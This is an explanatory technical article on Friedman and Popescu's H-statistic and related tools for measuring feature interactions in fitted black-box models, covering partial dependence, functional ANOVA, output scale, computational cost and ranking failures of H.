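# Measuring feature interactions in black-box models: the H-statistic and second-order effect plots

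## What does it mean for features to interact in a fitted model?

Two features of a predictive model interact when the effect of one on the prediction depends on the value of the other. A feature is any input the model uses, such as the size of a house or the age of a patient. Most summaries of a model describe its features one at a time and so leave out interactions. Many models, including neural networks and ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, are too complicated for anyone to find the interactions by reading the equations. Analysts therefore treat such a model as a black box, feeding in chosen inputs and working out the interactions from the predictions. *Predictive Learning via Rule Ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the H-statistic.

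Here, a fitted model is a function f that training has already fixed. It takes the feature values x₁, x₂, … and returns a number, the prediction f(x₁, x₂, …).

### Additivity and the difference test

A function is additive when it is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature: f = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Each feature then has the same effect whatever values the others take, though that effect can be nonlinear. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a table in which the predictions for x₁ = 1, 2 and 3 are 100, 90 and 70 when x₂ = 0, and 120, 110 and 90 when x₂ = 1. The effect of x₁ is nonlinear, but raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds 20 at every value of x₁, so the table is additive. If the prediction at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1 were 130 instead of 90, raising x₂ would add 60 there, and no sum of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂ could produce the table.

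The test for an interaction needs two values of each feature, a and a′ for the first and b and b′ for the second, with all other features held fixed. It combines four predictions:

f(a, b) − f(a′, b) − f(a, b′) + f(a′, b′)

This is the change in prediction when the first feature goes from a′ to a and the second equals b, minus the same change when the second equals b′. The result is always zero for an additive function, so one non-zero result is enough to establish an interaction. A zero result doesn't rule out an interaction beyond the four points used.

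Friedman and Popescu state the condition for numeric features with a derivative. Two features interact when

E[(∂²f / ∂x₁∂x₂)²] > 0,

where E is the average over the data. The square stops regions of opposite sign from cancelling. For x₁² + x₂ the mixed derivative is 0 everywhere, and for x₁x₂ it is 1. For categorical features they replace the derivative with finite differences. Tree models need differences too, because their predictions move in steps and the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Where two features do not interact, f splits into one function that ignores x₁ and another that ignores x₂.

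Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* has an example with four predicted house prices.

| Location | Small house | Big house | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 150,000 | 250,000 | +100,000 |
| Good | 200,000 | 400,000 | +200,000 |

Molnar starts from a base of 150,000 and adds 50,000 for a good location and 100,000 for a big house. These add up to 300,000 for a big house in a good location, but the model predicts 400,000, so the interaction accounts for the other 100,000. The difference test gives the same amount, 400,000 − 250,000 − 200,000 + 150,000 = 100,000. If the model had predicted 300,000 for that house, the test would have given zero.

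### Dependence on the output scale

Two features can interact on one scale of the output and not on another. Suppose a model's four predictions are 100, 200, 300 and 600, so that one feature doubles the prediction and the other triples it. On the raw scale, the test gives 600 − 300 − 200 + 100 = 200. On the log scale, doubling always adds log 2 and tripling always adds log 3, so the test gives zero. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) shows the same for the product x₁x₂ with both features spread evenly between 0 and 1, where taking the logarithm removes the interaction. Taking the logarithm can also create an interaction. In the additive version of the house table, a big house costs 67% more than a small one in a bad location but only 50% more in a good one, so size and location interact on the log scale.

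For classifiers, the usual choice of scale is between the probability p and the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where logistic regression adds up its terms. Dow, Norton and Donahoe (2019), in *Stata tip 134*, built an example from four probabilities. With the first feature off, switching on the second raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.10. With the first feature on, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.19. The difference test on probabilities gives +0.04. The odds rise by a factor of 2.11 in both cases, so there is no interaction in log-odds. On the log of the probability, the interaction is slightly negative, because the probability rises by a factor of 2 in the first case and 1.9 in the second.

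The cause is the S-shaped curve that converts log-odds to probabilities. *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022) notes that in medical risk models, a treatment effect that is constant in log-odds varies from patient to patient as a difference in risk. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 1.8% to only 4.7%. A logistic regression with no product terms therefore shows interactions between nearly all its influential features when an analyst reads its output as probabilities. These interactions are real if the question is how many more people will fall ill. They are little help in finding what the model has learned beyond adding up its inputs, and log-odds are the better scale for that question.

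Analysts measure interactions on different output scales. Gao and Sun use log-odds or log-rates, whereas Molnar applies the H-statistic to the class probabilities of a random forest. Software lets the user choose the scale. The scikit-learn page *Partial Dependence and Individual Conditional Expectation plots* lists both class probabilities and the decision function as possible outputs. In the SHAP library, the "raw" output of a binary XGBoost classifier (a widely used tree ensemble) is in log-odds, but users can choose probabilities instead. Two analysts can therefore report different interactions for the same model, and their results are hard to interpret unless they state the scale.

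If a feature raises the prediction at one value of the other feature and lowers it at another, no increasing transformation of the prediction can remove the interaction. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times* distinguishes interactions that reverse the order of the values from ones that preserve it. The house table has no reversal. Replacing its prices, from lowest to highest, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order and makes the table additive, although taking their logarithms would not make it additive.

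A genetics study shows how much the choice of scale can matter in practice. In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect of a polygenic score, which sums many small genetic effects, differs between the sexes for 32 traits in UK Biobank, a large British health database. For height, the interaction was highly significant in centimetres (p = 2 × 10⁻²⁹) but not significant on the log scale (p = 0.09). Of 188 significant interactions across all traits, 23.4% lost significance after a log transformation and 46.3% after some power transformation. Losing significance doesn't show that the effects are exactly additive, and the study used regressions rather than black-box models, but rescaling the outcome can change interactions in a black-box model in the same way.

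### Correlation, the model and the process behind the data

People often confuse correlation between features, interaction in the fitted model, and interaction in the process that generated the data. Correlation concerns only the features. Height and weight, for example, are correlated in a population whether or not anyone fits a model. The function x₁ + x₂ has no interaction however strongly x₁ and x₂ are correlated, and x₁x₂ has one even when they are independent.

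Anyone who can query a fitted model f can check whether features interact in it. Whether they interact in the process that generated the data is a separate question, because f only approximates that unknown function. *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026) uses different symbols for the true function and the trained model. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the true function lacks. Suppose the outcome depends only on x₁², and x₂ is nearly a copy of x₁. The product x₁x₂ then fits the data about as well as x₁² does, and a learning algorithm may use either. Noise has a similar effect. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features, even when the data have none.

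A fitted model can also miss interactions that exist in the process that generated the data. An ensemble of trees with one split each, for example, cannot represent any interaction. On simulated data with known interactions, Friedman and Popescu's model recovered the true function with an error of 0.18, compared with 0.43 for a version restricted to main effects. Querying the restricted model would have shown no interactions, even though the process had them.

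### Partial dependence

A model with many features raises a practical difficulty, since the difference test gives a separate answer for every setting of the features outside the pair. Partial dependence (PD) averages over them. The partial dependence on x₁ at the value a is the mean prediction when x₁ equals a and the other features keep their distribution in the data:

PD₁(a) = E[f(a, X₂, …, Xₚ)]

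To estimate the partial dependence PD₁(a) from n rows of data, an analyst sets x₁ to a in every row, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model on the altered rows and averages the n predictions. Setting x₁ to a and x₂ to b gives the PD surface, PD₁₂(a, b). The analyst then centres each function by subtracting its mean over the data. Otherwise, every function would include the model's overall average, which would distort any comparison of the surface with the sum of the two single-feature functions.

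The house model is small enough to do by hand. Take a data set of four houses, one for each cell of the table. Setting all four to "big" gives predictions of 400,000 twice and 250,000 twice, with a mean of 325,000; setting them to "small" gives a mean of 175,000. For location the means are 300,000 (good) and 200,000 (bad), and the overall mean is 250,000. With only two features the PD surface is the model itself. After centring, in thousands:

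| House | PD surface | Location | Size | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, big | +150 | +50 | +75 | +25 |
| Good, small | −50 | +50 | −75 | −25 |
| Bad, big | 0 | −50 | +75 | −25 |
| Bad, small | −100 | −50 | −75 | +25 |

Friedman and Popescu show that if two features do not interact, their centred partial dependence (PD) surface equals the sum of their centred single-feature PD functions. Any difference between the surface and that sum therefore shows that the features interact. A difference of zero is weaker evidence that they do not, because averaging over x₃ can cancel a three-way interaction such as x₁x₂x₃.

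These numbers depend on both the model and the data. If there are three houses in bad locations for every one in a good location, the average effect of size falls from 150,000 to 125,000, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

### Splitting a model into main effects and interactions

The remainder of 25,000 looks nothing like Molnar's interaction of 100,000, yet both describe the same four prices. Molnar measures everything from a small house in a bad location, and the centred version measures from averages. Algebra alone does not favour either. Lengerich and colleagues discuss a case with continuous features that comes down to an identity:

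x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side appears to have two main effects and an interaction, and the right side only an interaction.

The functional decomposition, also known as functional ANOVA, removes the ambiguity. It writes the model as a constant plus main effects, plus pairwise interactions, plus higher-order terms:

f(x) = g₀ + Σ gⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ gⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) + …

When the features are independent, the terms are unique if each term averages to zero over each of its features, with its other features held at any values. *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) states this theorem and credits it to Hooker and Owen. For dependent features, statisticians use a weighted form of the condition. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean zero, the left side of the identity meets the condition, but the right side does not, because (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) averages over x₂ to x₁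 + 1, which includes a main effect of x₁.

*GRANITE* (2026) describes how to compute the terms using only averaging and subtraction. The constant g₀ is the mean prediction. Averaging out all the other features and subtracting the constant gives a feature's main effect, which is its centred partial dependence. Averaging out everything but a pair of features, then subtracting the constant and both main effects, gives the pairwise interaction. The last column of the house table is the pairwise interaction computed this way.

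The condition changes what counts as an interaction, even in simple cases. Consider two independent features that are each equally often 0 and 1. Lengerich and colleagues show that the functions AND (1 only if both features are 1) and OR (1 if either is) have the same kind of interaction, although they look like different kinds of joint effect. Both consist of main effects plus the pattern of XOR, which depends only on whether the two features differ. The interaction is 0.25 in size for every combination of values, and its sign in AND is the opposite of its sign in OR.

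They use the same reasoning to reinterpret an earlier simulation study of random forests on genetic data. Its "interaction only" design contained only the product of two variants, and its "synergistic" design added a separate effect for each variant. After decomposition, the interactions in the two designs are equally strong, but the main effects are 0.5 in the "interaction only" design and three times as large in the "synergistic" one. Comparing how well a method finds interactions under such designs therefore partly means comparing main effects.

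The same mistake can lead people to misread a real model. In a tree ensemble that Lengerich and colleagues trained on California house prices, the raw interaction term for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Moving the main effects out of that term removed the artefact without changing any predictions.

When the features are independent, the terms are also uncorrelated, as *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) notes, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's predictions. For the four houses, in squared thousands, location contributes 50² = 2,500, size 75² = 5,625 and the interaction 25² = 625, for a total of 8,750. The interaction therefore accounts for about 7% of the variance in predicted price.

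## How does Friedman's H-statistic turn an interaction into a number?

Friedman and Popescu's H-statistic divides the size of an interaction by the size of a larger effect that contains it. The pairwise version measures the interaction between two features, while the total version measures all interactions involving one feature.

### The pairwise statistic

The pairwise statistic starts from the remainder in the house table: the centred PD surface minus the two centred single-feature PD functions. Friedman and Popescu square the remainder at every row of the data, add up the squares and divide by the sum of the squared surface:

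H²ⱼₖ = Σᵢ [PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PDₖ(xᵢₖ)]² / Σᵢ PDⱼₖ(xᵢⱼ, xᵢₖ)²

Here xᵢⱼ is the value of feature j in row i. The centred surface has a mean of zero, so the denominator is its variance multiplied by the number of rows. H² is therefore the share of the surface's variance that the two single-feature functions do not reproduce, and H is its square root. The sums run over the rows of the data rather than an evenly spaced grid, so common combinations of values count more than rare ones.

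In the table of four houses, the remainder has a magnitude of 25 in every cell, so the numerator is 4 × 625 = 2,500. The denominator is 150² + 50² + 0² + 100² = 35,000, so H² is about 0.07 and H is about 0.27. H² matches the interaction's 7% share of the variance in predicted price because the model has no other features.

For a simpler example, let f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or +1 with equal probability. Averaging over x₂ removes both terms that contain it, so the partial dependence on x₁ is just x₁. Likewise, the partial dependence on x₂ is x₂.

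| x₁ | x₂ | PD surface | Sum of single-feature PDs | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 3 | 2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

The squared remainders add up to 4 and the squared surface values to 12, so H² = 1/3 and H = 0.58.

*Estimate the strength of interaction effects*, Ridgeway's manual page for the R package gbm, gives a general formula for models of this kind. For features with mean 0 and variance 1, H = β₃/√(β₁² + β₂² + β₃²), where β₁ and β₂ are the coefficients of the two features and β₃ is the coefficient of the interaction term. Ridgeway assumes only that the features are uncorrelated, but the formula is exact when they are independent. Setting all three coefficients to 1 gives √(1/3), as in the table.

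H² is 0 when the surface is additive. It is 1 when both single-feature functions are flat, so the whole joint effect is interaction, as with f = x₁x₂. Correlated features can raise it above 1.

### The total statistic

A feature j that interacts with nothing contributes a separate term to the model. The centred prediction is then PDⱼ(xⱼ) + PD₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ), where x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j. PD₋ⱼ is the mean prediction when those features keep the values they have in a given row and feature j varies as it does in the data. The total statistic measures how far the model departs from this sum:

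H²ⱼ = Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − PDⱼ(xᵢⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(xᵢ,₋ⱼ)]² / Σᵢ f(xᵢ)²

The numerator of the total statistic covers every interaction involving feature j, including those among three or more features. The denominator is the variation of the whole prediction, so the total statistic behaves differently from the pairwise one.

Suppose the example gains a third independent feature, also −1 or +1, so that f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 2x₃. Averaging over x₃ removes the new term from the PD surface of x₁ and x₂, so their pairwise H² stays at 1/3. For the total statistic of x₁, PD₁ is x₁ and PD₋₁ is x₂ + 2x₃. Subtracting both from f leaves x₁x₂, which has a mean square of 1. The four terms of the model are uncorrelated, so the variance of the predictions is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 7. The total H² of x₁ is therefore 1/7, and H is 0.38. A larger coefficient on x₃ would lower the total further without changing the interaction.

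The total statistic has the same denominator for every feature. Mayer points out in *Package 'hstats'* that this makes the totals comparable across features, whereas each pairwise H² has its own denominator. But the totals do not add up to the share of variance due to interactions. In the example, x₁ and x₂ each have a total H² of 1/7, but both figures describe the same interaction. Mayer's package also computes the share of variance that all the main effects together leave unexplained, which is 1/7 here.

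### The order of screening

A model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs of features. Friedman and Popescu reduce the work by starting with the features that matter to the predictions, which they say are often a small subset. They compute the total H for each of these, and then the pairwise H between each feature with a high total and the others. If a feature interacts with more than one other, they then test for three-way interactions.

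The importance measure in the first step has to count interactions. A feature that acts only through an interaction has a flat PD function, so a ranking based on main effects would drop it. Friedman and Popescu avoid this in their models, which consist largely of if-then rules, by dividing each rule's importance equally among the features it uses.

Mayer suggests choosing the pairs by total H instead of importance. By default, the hstats package computes pairwise statistics only for the five features with the highest totals, which makes ten pairs. When the features are independent, the numerator for a pair cannot exceed the numerator of either member's total, so a feature with a total of zero has no pairwise interactions. But a feature with a low total can still have a much larger pairwise H², as x₁ does above.

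Molnar's *Feature Interaction* calculates the total H-statistics and then the pairwise ones for a random forest that predicts the sex of penguins from body measurements. Body mass has the highest total H-statistic, and the pairwise statistics show that it interacts mostly with bill depth and species.

### The algorithm and its cost

For a pair of features and n rows of data, the calculation needs the PD surface and both single-feature PD functions at every row's values. Each value is an average of n predictions, so evaluating one function at all n rows takes n² predictions, and a pair takes 3n². The total statistic takes 2n² for its two PD functions, plus n predictions on the original rows. Molnar reverses these figures, giving 2n² for a pair and 3n² for the total, but the formulas support the count here. So does the source code of *Feature interactions* in Molnar's R package iml, which builds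 three PD functions for a pair and two for a total.

With 5,000 rows, one pair needs 75 million predictions. When there are many pairs, reusing the single-feature functions saves some of that work, because each extra pair then needs only a new surface. Repeated values also reduce the number of predictions. Two features with ten distinct values each have at most 100 distinct combinations, so their surface takes at most 100n predictions.

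According to the *hstats* documentation, the number of predictions for n rows and p features grows with n²p for the totals and with n²p² for all the pairs. The documentation recommends using a sample of about 500 rows and limiting the pairwise stage to a number of features that grows with √p. For 100 features and 500 rows, computing every pair takes about 1.26 billion predictions, while computing all the totals and then ten pairs takes about 52 million.

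### Sampling and the variance it adds

The two R packages that work with any model, hstats and iml, sample the data differently. By default, hstats draws 500 rows and uses them both as the points where it evaluates the PD functions and as the data it averages over. The iml package draws only 30 rows as evaluation points but averages over the full data. With 5,000 rows of data, the statistic for one pair of features takes 750,000 predictions in hstats and 450,000 in iml.

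iml calculates the averages as precisely as the data allow, but it takes the numerator and denominator of H from 30 points each. In the model x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, a quarter of all rows have both features at +1, where the surface is highest. If 5 of the 30 sampled rows have both features at +1, 8 have each of the two mixed combinations and 9 have both at −1, H is 0.67 instead of 0.58. With 10, 7, 7 and 6 rows in the same order, it is 0.53. About one sample in five contains 5 or fewer rows with both features at +1. A difference of 0.1 between two of iml's values can therefore be sampling noise.

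The hstats documentation warns that estimates from small subsets are "typically not very robust" and advises raising the limit of 500 rows. Molnar recommends repeating the calculation a few times to see whether the result is stable. hstats can also replace the values of a numeric feature with the midpoints of 50 quantile bins, which leaves fewer distinct values at which to evaluate the single-feature functions. This approximation roughly halved the running time in the package's own example.

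Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, measured the error that comes from averaging over too few rows. They trained XGBoost models on 96 datasets, split each model into main effects and interactions, and compared the mean absolute size of the leading components. Averaging over 50 rows instead of the full training data changed the size of at least one leading component by more than 30% in 18 datasets, and averaging over 100 rows did so in 9. Liu and colleagues did not compute H, but H depends on the same PD functions. They suggest comparing the results from 100 rows with those from 200 to check whether 100 rows are enough.

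### Faster calculation for tree models

Decision trees allow a shortcut that avoids averaging over rows. At a split on one of the chosen features, it follows the branch that matches the feature's value. At a split on any other feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training rows that went each way. According to the hstats documentation, gbm computes its H-statistics this way. The shortcut only approximates the PD functions, and it is not a black-box method because it uses the structure of the trees.

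The approximation can be poor. When features are correlated, it can give different results for two trees with identical predictions, and more data does not necessarily remove the error. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the approximation was off by more than 30% in 33 of the 96 datasets, and it did worse than averaging over 50 rows. In a model of high incomes, the exact calculation gave a slightly positive interaction at prime working age between age and being a husband, while the approximation gave zero.

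Newer algorithms are fast and exact for trees. Liu and colleagues' FastPD records, for each leaf, which data rows would reach it if the tree ignored its splits on the chosen features. It can then look up any PD value without going back through the data, so its running time grows with n rather than n². On 8,000 rows with seven features, FastPD computed the PD functions for every subset of features in 1.26 seconds, while the direct method took 13,722 seconds. Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker (2026), in *WOODELF++*, report that their algorithm computes PD curves and surfaces on 400,000 rows up to six times faster than FastPD and up to five orders of magnitude faster than scikit-learn. It also directly returns the remainder in the numerator of H². Analysts of tree ensembles therefore have little reason to accept the noise of a 30-row or 500-row sample. Other models, such as neural networks, still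 require the direct method and its n² predictions.

### H or H squared

Some software reports H and some reports H². The iml help page *Feature interactions* describes the interaction strength as a proportion of variance, which is true of H², but the function returns H. The hstats package returns H² by default. The gbm package returns H for its own boosted trees, and h2o has a function that returns H for its boosted trees and XGBoost models. In Python, *sklearn gbmi* computes H for gradient-boosting models and has a function that covers all pairs without redundant calculations. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes the total statistic for rule ensembles in its squared form.

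| Software | Models | Default output | Default sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iml | any | H | 30 evaluation rows |
| hstats | any | H² | 500 rows |
| Ridgeway's gbm | its own boosted trees | H | all rows supplied |
| h2o | its own boosted trees and XGBoost | H | not stated |

The difference is greatest for weak interactions, where an H² of 0.01 is an H of 0.10. The hstats documentation uses an XGBoost model of the logarithm of house prices in Miami as an example. Interactions with distance to the ocean account for about 6% of the variance in the predictions, and the interaction between that distance and the age of the house accounts for about 8.5% of the variance of their joint effect. Reported as H, these results would be about 0.24 and 0.29, and a reader who mistook them for shares of variance would overestimate the interactions by a factor of three or four.

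Several of these programs have trouble computing the statistic when main effects are weak. If neither feature of a pair affects the model, the formula gives 0/0, and Ridgeway warns that rounding errors can also produce values above 1. The h2o function returns "not a number" when weak main effects and rounding errors make the calculation invalid.

### Friedman and Popescu's simulated example

Friedman and Popescu first tried the statistics on artificial data, where they knew which features interacted. They generated 5,000 rows with 100 features, each taking one of the values 0, 0.1, …, 0.9 at random. The outcome depended on only eight of them:

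9 exp(−3[(1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₂)² + (1 − x₃)²]) − 0.8 exp(−2(x₄ − x₅)) + 2 sin²(πx₆) − 2.5(x₇ − x₈)

The added noise has half the standard deviation of this function. The first term is large only when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all high, so it contains a three-way interaction as well as interactions between each pair. The second term multiplies a function of x₄ by a function of x₅, so it is a two-way interaction. The effect of x₆ is strongly curved but additive, and x₇ and x₈ have straight-line effects.

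Friedman and Popescu fitted a RuleFit ensemble, their own method, which sums linear terms and if-then rules taken from small decision trees. None of the 92 irrelevant features reached more than 5% of the importance of the eight relevant ones. Friedman and Popescu then plotted H for the first ten features, after subtracting its average value in ten artificial datasets without interactions.

The totals were high for x₁, x₂ and x₃ and somewhat lower for x₄ and x₅. They showed no evidence of interactions for x₆ to x₁₀, of which x₉ and x₁₀ were irrelevant features. The pairwise statistics showed x₁ interacting mainly with x₂ and x₃, while x₄ and x₅ interacted only with each other. Of the three-way statistics for x₁ and x₂ with a third feature, the one for x₃ stood out. The procedure thus found both planted interactions and no false ones among the features it examined.

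The formula also shows what values of H to expect from interactions that Friedman and Popescu call strong. For the true function without noise, the total H is 0.33 for each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ and 0.17 for x₄ and x₅, in line with the order they found. The pairwise H is 0.45 for x₁ and x₂ and 0.37 for x₄ and x₅, so these interactions account for only 20% and 13% of the variance of the pairs' joint effects (H²). An interaction that an analyst would want to find can therefore have an H far below 1.

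This was a favourable test. It used a single dataset with many rows and unrelated features, and Friedman and Popescu chose the function to illustrate the statistics. They note that real problems usually involve many interactions of varying strength, and seldom show such a sharp divide between strong interactions and no interaction.

### The Boston housing result

Their second example used a standard dataset of 506 neighbourhoods in the Boston area, with 13 features for predicting the median house value. Allowing interactions lowered the cross-validated prediction error from 0.37 to 0.33, on a scale where always predicting the median scores 1. A linear model had an error of 0.49, so curved main effects improved the predictions more than interactions did.

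The total H was clearly above its no-interaction level for five features: air pollution, number of rooms, distance to employment centres, pupil–teacher ratio and the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status". Friedman and Popescu examined two of these further. They found that the number of rooms interacted with pollution and with the pupil–teacher ratio, while the lower-status percentage interacted with pollution and with distance to employment centres. They found no evidence of a three-way interaction involving either feature.

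Nobody knows the true interactions in these data, so the result cannot be checked as the simulation could. But it shows why Friedman and Popescu measure interactions on the whole model instead of reading them from its rules. The most important rule with more than one feature combines distance, pupil–teacher ratio and the lower-status percentage, yet the three-way statistics gave no evidence of a three-way interaction involving the lower-status percentage. Rules that share features can partly cancel one another, so a rule with three features does not establish a three-way interaction.

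The rule also helps show how far to trust the interaction between distance and the lower-status percentage. The PD surface for that pair rises sharply where both are very small. The rule adds about $10,000 to the predicted value in much the same region, but it applies to only five of the 506 neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay and Beacon Hill.

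## Why can H rank a weak interaction above a strong one?

The pairwise H² divides an interaction by the joint effect of its two features, so it also depends on their main effects. Strong main effects make the denominator large and H² small. If the model barely uses either feature, the denominator is close to zero, and even a tiny interaction can bring H² close to 1. Sorting pairs by H can therefore rank interactions that hardly change any prediction above ones that change predictions a lot.

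### The denominator and the reversal condition

Gao and Sun work out the effect exactly for a PD surface on a grid of values. They weight each cell by the product of its row weight and its column weight, and split the surface into a main effect for each feature and a remainder. With product weights, the remainder averages to zero along every row and column, so the mean squares of the parts add up to the variance of the surface. If M is the main-effect energy (the mean squares of the two main effects added together) and D is the interaction energy, then

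H² = D / (M + D) = 1 / (1 + M/D)

For the four houses, in squared thousands, M is 2,500 + 5,625 = 8,125 and D is 625, which gives the H² of 0.07 found earlier. When H² comes from the rows of the data instead of a grid, the identity holds for independent features, apart from sampling error.

The second form of the equation shows that H² depends only on the ratio M/D. Suppose that pair u has more interaction energy than pair v, and that both have some. H² places v above u exactly when

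Mᵤ/Dᵤ > Mᵥ/Dᵥ

If the house-price model had two more features, with an interaction of ±5,000 and a single main effect of ±10,000, their H² would be 25/(100 + 25) = 0.20. That is almost three times the H² of location and size, even though the interaction between location and size is five times as large. H² and D would always rank pairs in the same order if all pairs had the same main-effect energy.

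Adding a function of one feature to a model changes M but not D, because the subtraction in the numerator removes it. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, note that H is therefore sensitive to main effects. In one of their test functions, the slope of x₂ is −8, plus 8 when x₁ is positive and plus 16 when x₃ is 0. Each condition holds half the time. D is four times as large for x₂ and x₃ as for x₂ and x₁, and H² is also higher, at 0.80 against 0.50. If the prediction also fell by 9 whenever x₃ was 1, H² for x₂ and x₃ would drop to 0.45, below that for x₂ and x₁, although neither interaction had changed.

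### An H of 1 for a negligible interaction

Gao and Sun give an extreme example, with four independent features that are each −1 or +1 with equal probability:

f = 10x₁ + x₁x₂ + e·x₃x₄

The fitted model is the true function, 10x₁ + x₁x₂, plus a small error term in x₃ and x₄. Averaging over x₃ and x₄ removes the error, so the surface for x₁ and x₂ is 10x₁ + x₁x₂. The surface for x₃ and x₄ contains only the error, because averaging over x₁ and x₂ removes the other terms.

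| Pair | PD surface | M | D | H² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 10x₁ + x₁x₂ | 100 | 1 | 1/101 |
| x₃ and x₄ | e·x₃x₄ | 0 | e² | 1 |

With e = 0.001, the false interaction moves predictions by 0.001 and the real one by 1. H² still ranks the false pair first, as it would for any e above zero. Training on more data might shrink e but would not change the ranking. The interaction energy ranks the real pair first whenever e is below 1.

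H can rank a weak interaction above a strong one because H² depends on the shape of a surface, not its size. An additive surface has an H² of 0 and a surface that is all interaction has an H² of 1, however close to flat they are. H² therefore has no sensible value for a flat surface.

Energy ranks pairs more accurately as the model improves. Gao and Sun prove that it ranks every interacting pair above every non-interacting pair once the root-mean-square error in each estimated surface is less than half the root-mean-square size of the weakest real interaction. Removing main effects cannot enlarge the error, so the estimated interaction for a non-interacting pair is no larger than the error. The error can shrink a real interaction by at most its own size, which leaves the real interaction larger than any false one. The result covers only pairs whose PD surfaces interact, so it does not apply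 to interactions that averaging cancels.

H² can rank a weak interaction above a strong one, and the risk grows with the number of irrelevant features. The 92 irrelevant features in Friedman and Popescu's simulation form 4,186 pairs. If the fitted model gives any of these pairs a small joint effect that is mostly non-additive, H² can rank that pair at the top.

### Two tests on Friedman's benchmark

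Researchers often test interaction measures on a function that Jerome Friedman published in 1991:

10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅

The usual version has ten independent features, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Five of them are irrelevant, and the only interaction is between x₁ and x₂. Even without noise or fitting error, this pair has an H² of only 0.16, or an H of 0.40, because main effects make up most of its joint effect. A pair of irrelevant features outranks it if interaction accounts for more than 16% of the variation in that pair's tiny joint effect.

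Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018) ran into this problem in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* when they fitted boosted trees to 500 simulated rows. H ranked x₈ with x₉ and x₇ with x₁₀ as the strongest interactions, although none of these features affects the outcome, and it did not pick out the interaction between x₁ and x₂. They reported the result as surprising and did not trace its cause, but the formula leads us to expect irrelevant pairs at the top.

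Their own measure starts from the idea that a feature is important if its PD curve varies a lot. To apply it to a pair, they take the PD surface, fix x₂ at one value and calculate the standard deviation of the surface along x₁. This is the importance of x₁ at that value of x₂. They repeat the step for every value of x₂ and take the standard deviation of the results, which is large if the importance of x₁ changes with x₂. Then they swap the features and average the two answers. This measure ranked the pair x₁ and x₂ first on both the same boosted trees and a neural network.

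This measure can miss an interaction entirely. For the model x₁x₂, with features of −1 or +1, the surface has a standard deviation along x₁ of 1 at both values of x₂, because the effect changes direction but not size. The measure is the spread of these two numbers, so it is 0 even though the whole effect is interaction. With main effects added, the model becomes x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, and the standard deviation is 2 when x₂ is +1 and 0 when x₂ is −1. The spread is now 1, and swapping the features gives 1 again. Main effects therefore influence this measure too, as Herbinger and colleagues point out, and here they raise the score instead of lowering it.

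Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021) tested the denominator's effect more directly in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*. They fitted one random forest to 1,000 rows from the benchmark and calculated H for every pair with and without the denominator. The unnormalised version is √D, the square root of the interaction energy, and has the same units as the prediction. Both versions showed the interaction between x₁ and x₂. The normalised H also showed many strong interactions among the five irrelevant features, most of which disappeared in the unnormalised version. Both versions used the same model, so the denominator must have produced the interactions that disappeared.

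Removing the denominator still leaves some spurious interactions. When Inglis and colleagues replaced x₅ with 0.3x₅ + 0.7x₄, giving x₄ and x₅ a correlation of about 0.92, and fitted another forest, unnormalised H showed a moderate interaction between the two features, although the function has none. Even with independent features, it showed faint interactions among the relevant ones. Inglis and colleagues attribute these to bias in the forest, which cannot predict values outside the range of the training outcomes. Normalised H thus tends to go wrong among features with almost no effect, while unnormalised H tends to go wrong among features with large effects that the model has fitted imperfectly.

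An unnormalised score should also be interpreted in its units. In a boosted model of cervical cancer risk, Inglis and colleagues found a moderate score for the interaction between the number of sexually transmitted diseases and the number of sexual partners, but the partial dependence surface looked flat. They chose their cutoff, 0.08, from the distribution of scores. On the log-odds scale they used, a change of 0.08 changes the odds by only about 8%, so a pair can stand out from the other pairs in a model and still have little effect.

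### How often H reverses the order

Gao and Sun counted these reversals in models fitted during 96 runs on functions with known interactions. They recorded H² and energy for every pair of features and compared each interacting pair with each non-interacting pair from the same run. Energy ranked the interacting pair higher in 99.4% of the 353,744 comparisons. H² ranked the non-interacting pair higher in 7.5% of the comparisons that energy got right.

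Even if a false pair outranks a true one just 7.5% of the time, many false pairs can rank above a true one when they greatly outnumber the true pairs. A model with 30 features has 435 pairs. If ten of those pairs interact, the other 425 are false, and about 32 of them would outrank an average true pair. Of the false pairs that reached the top 15 by H², 88% consisted of two irrelevant features.

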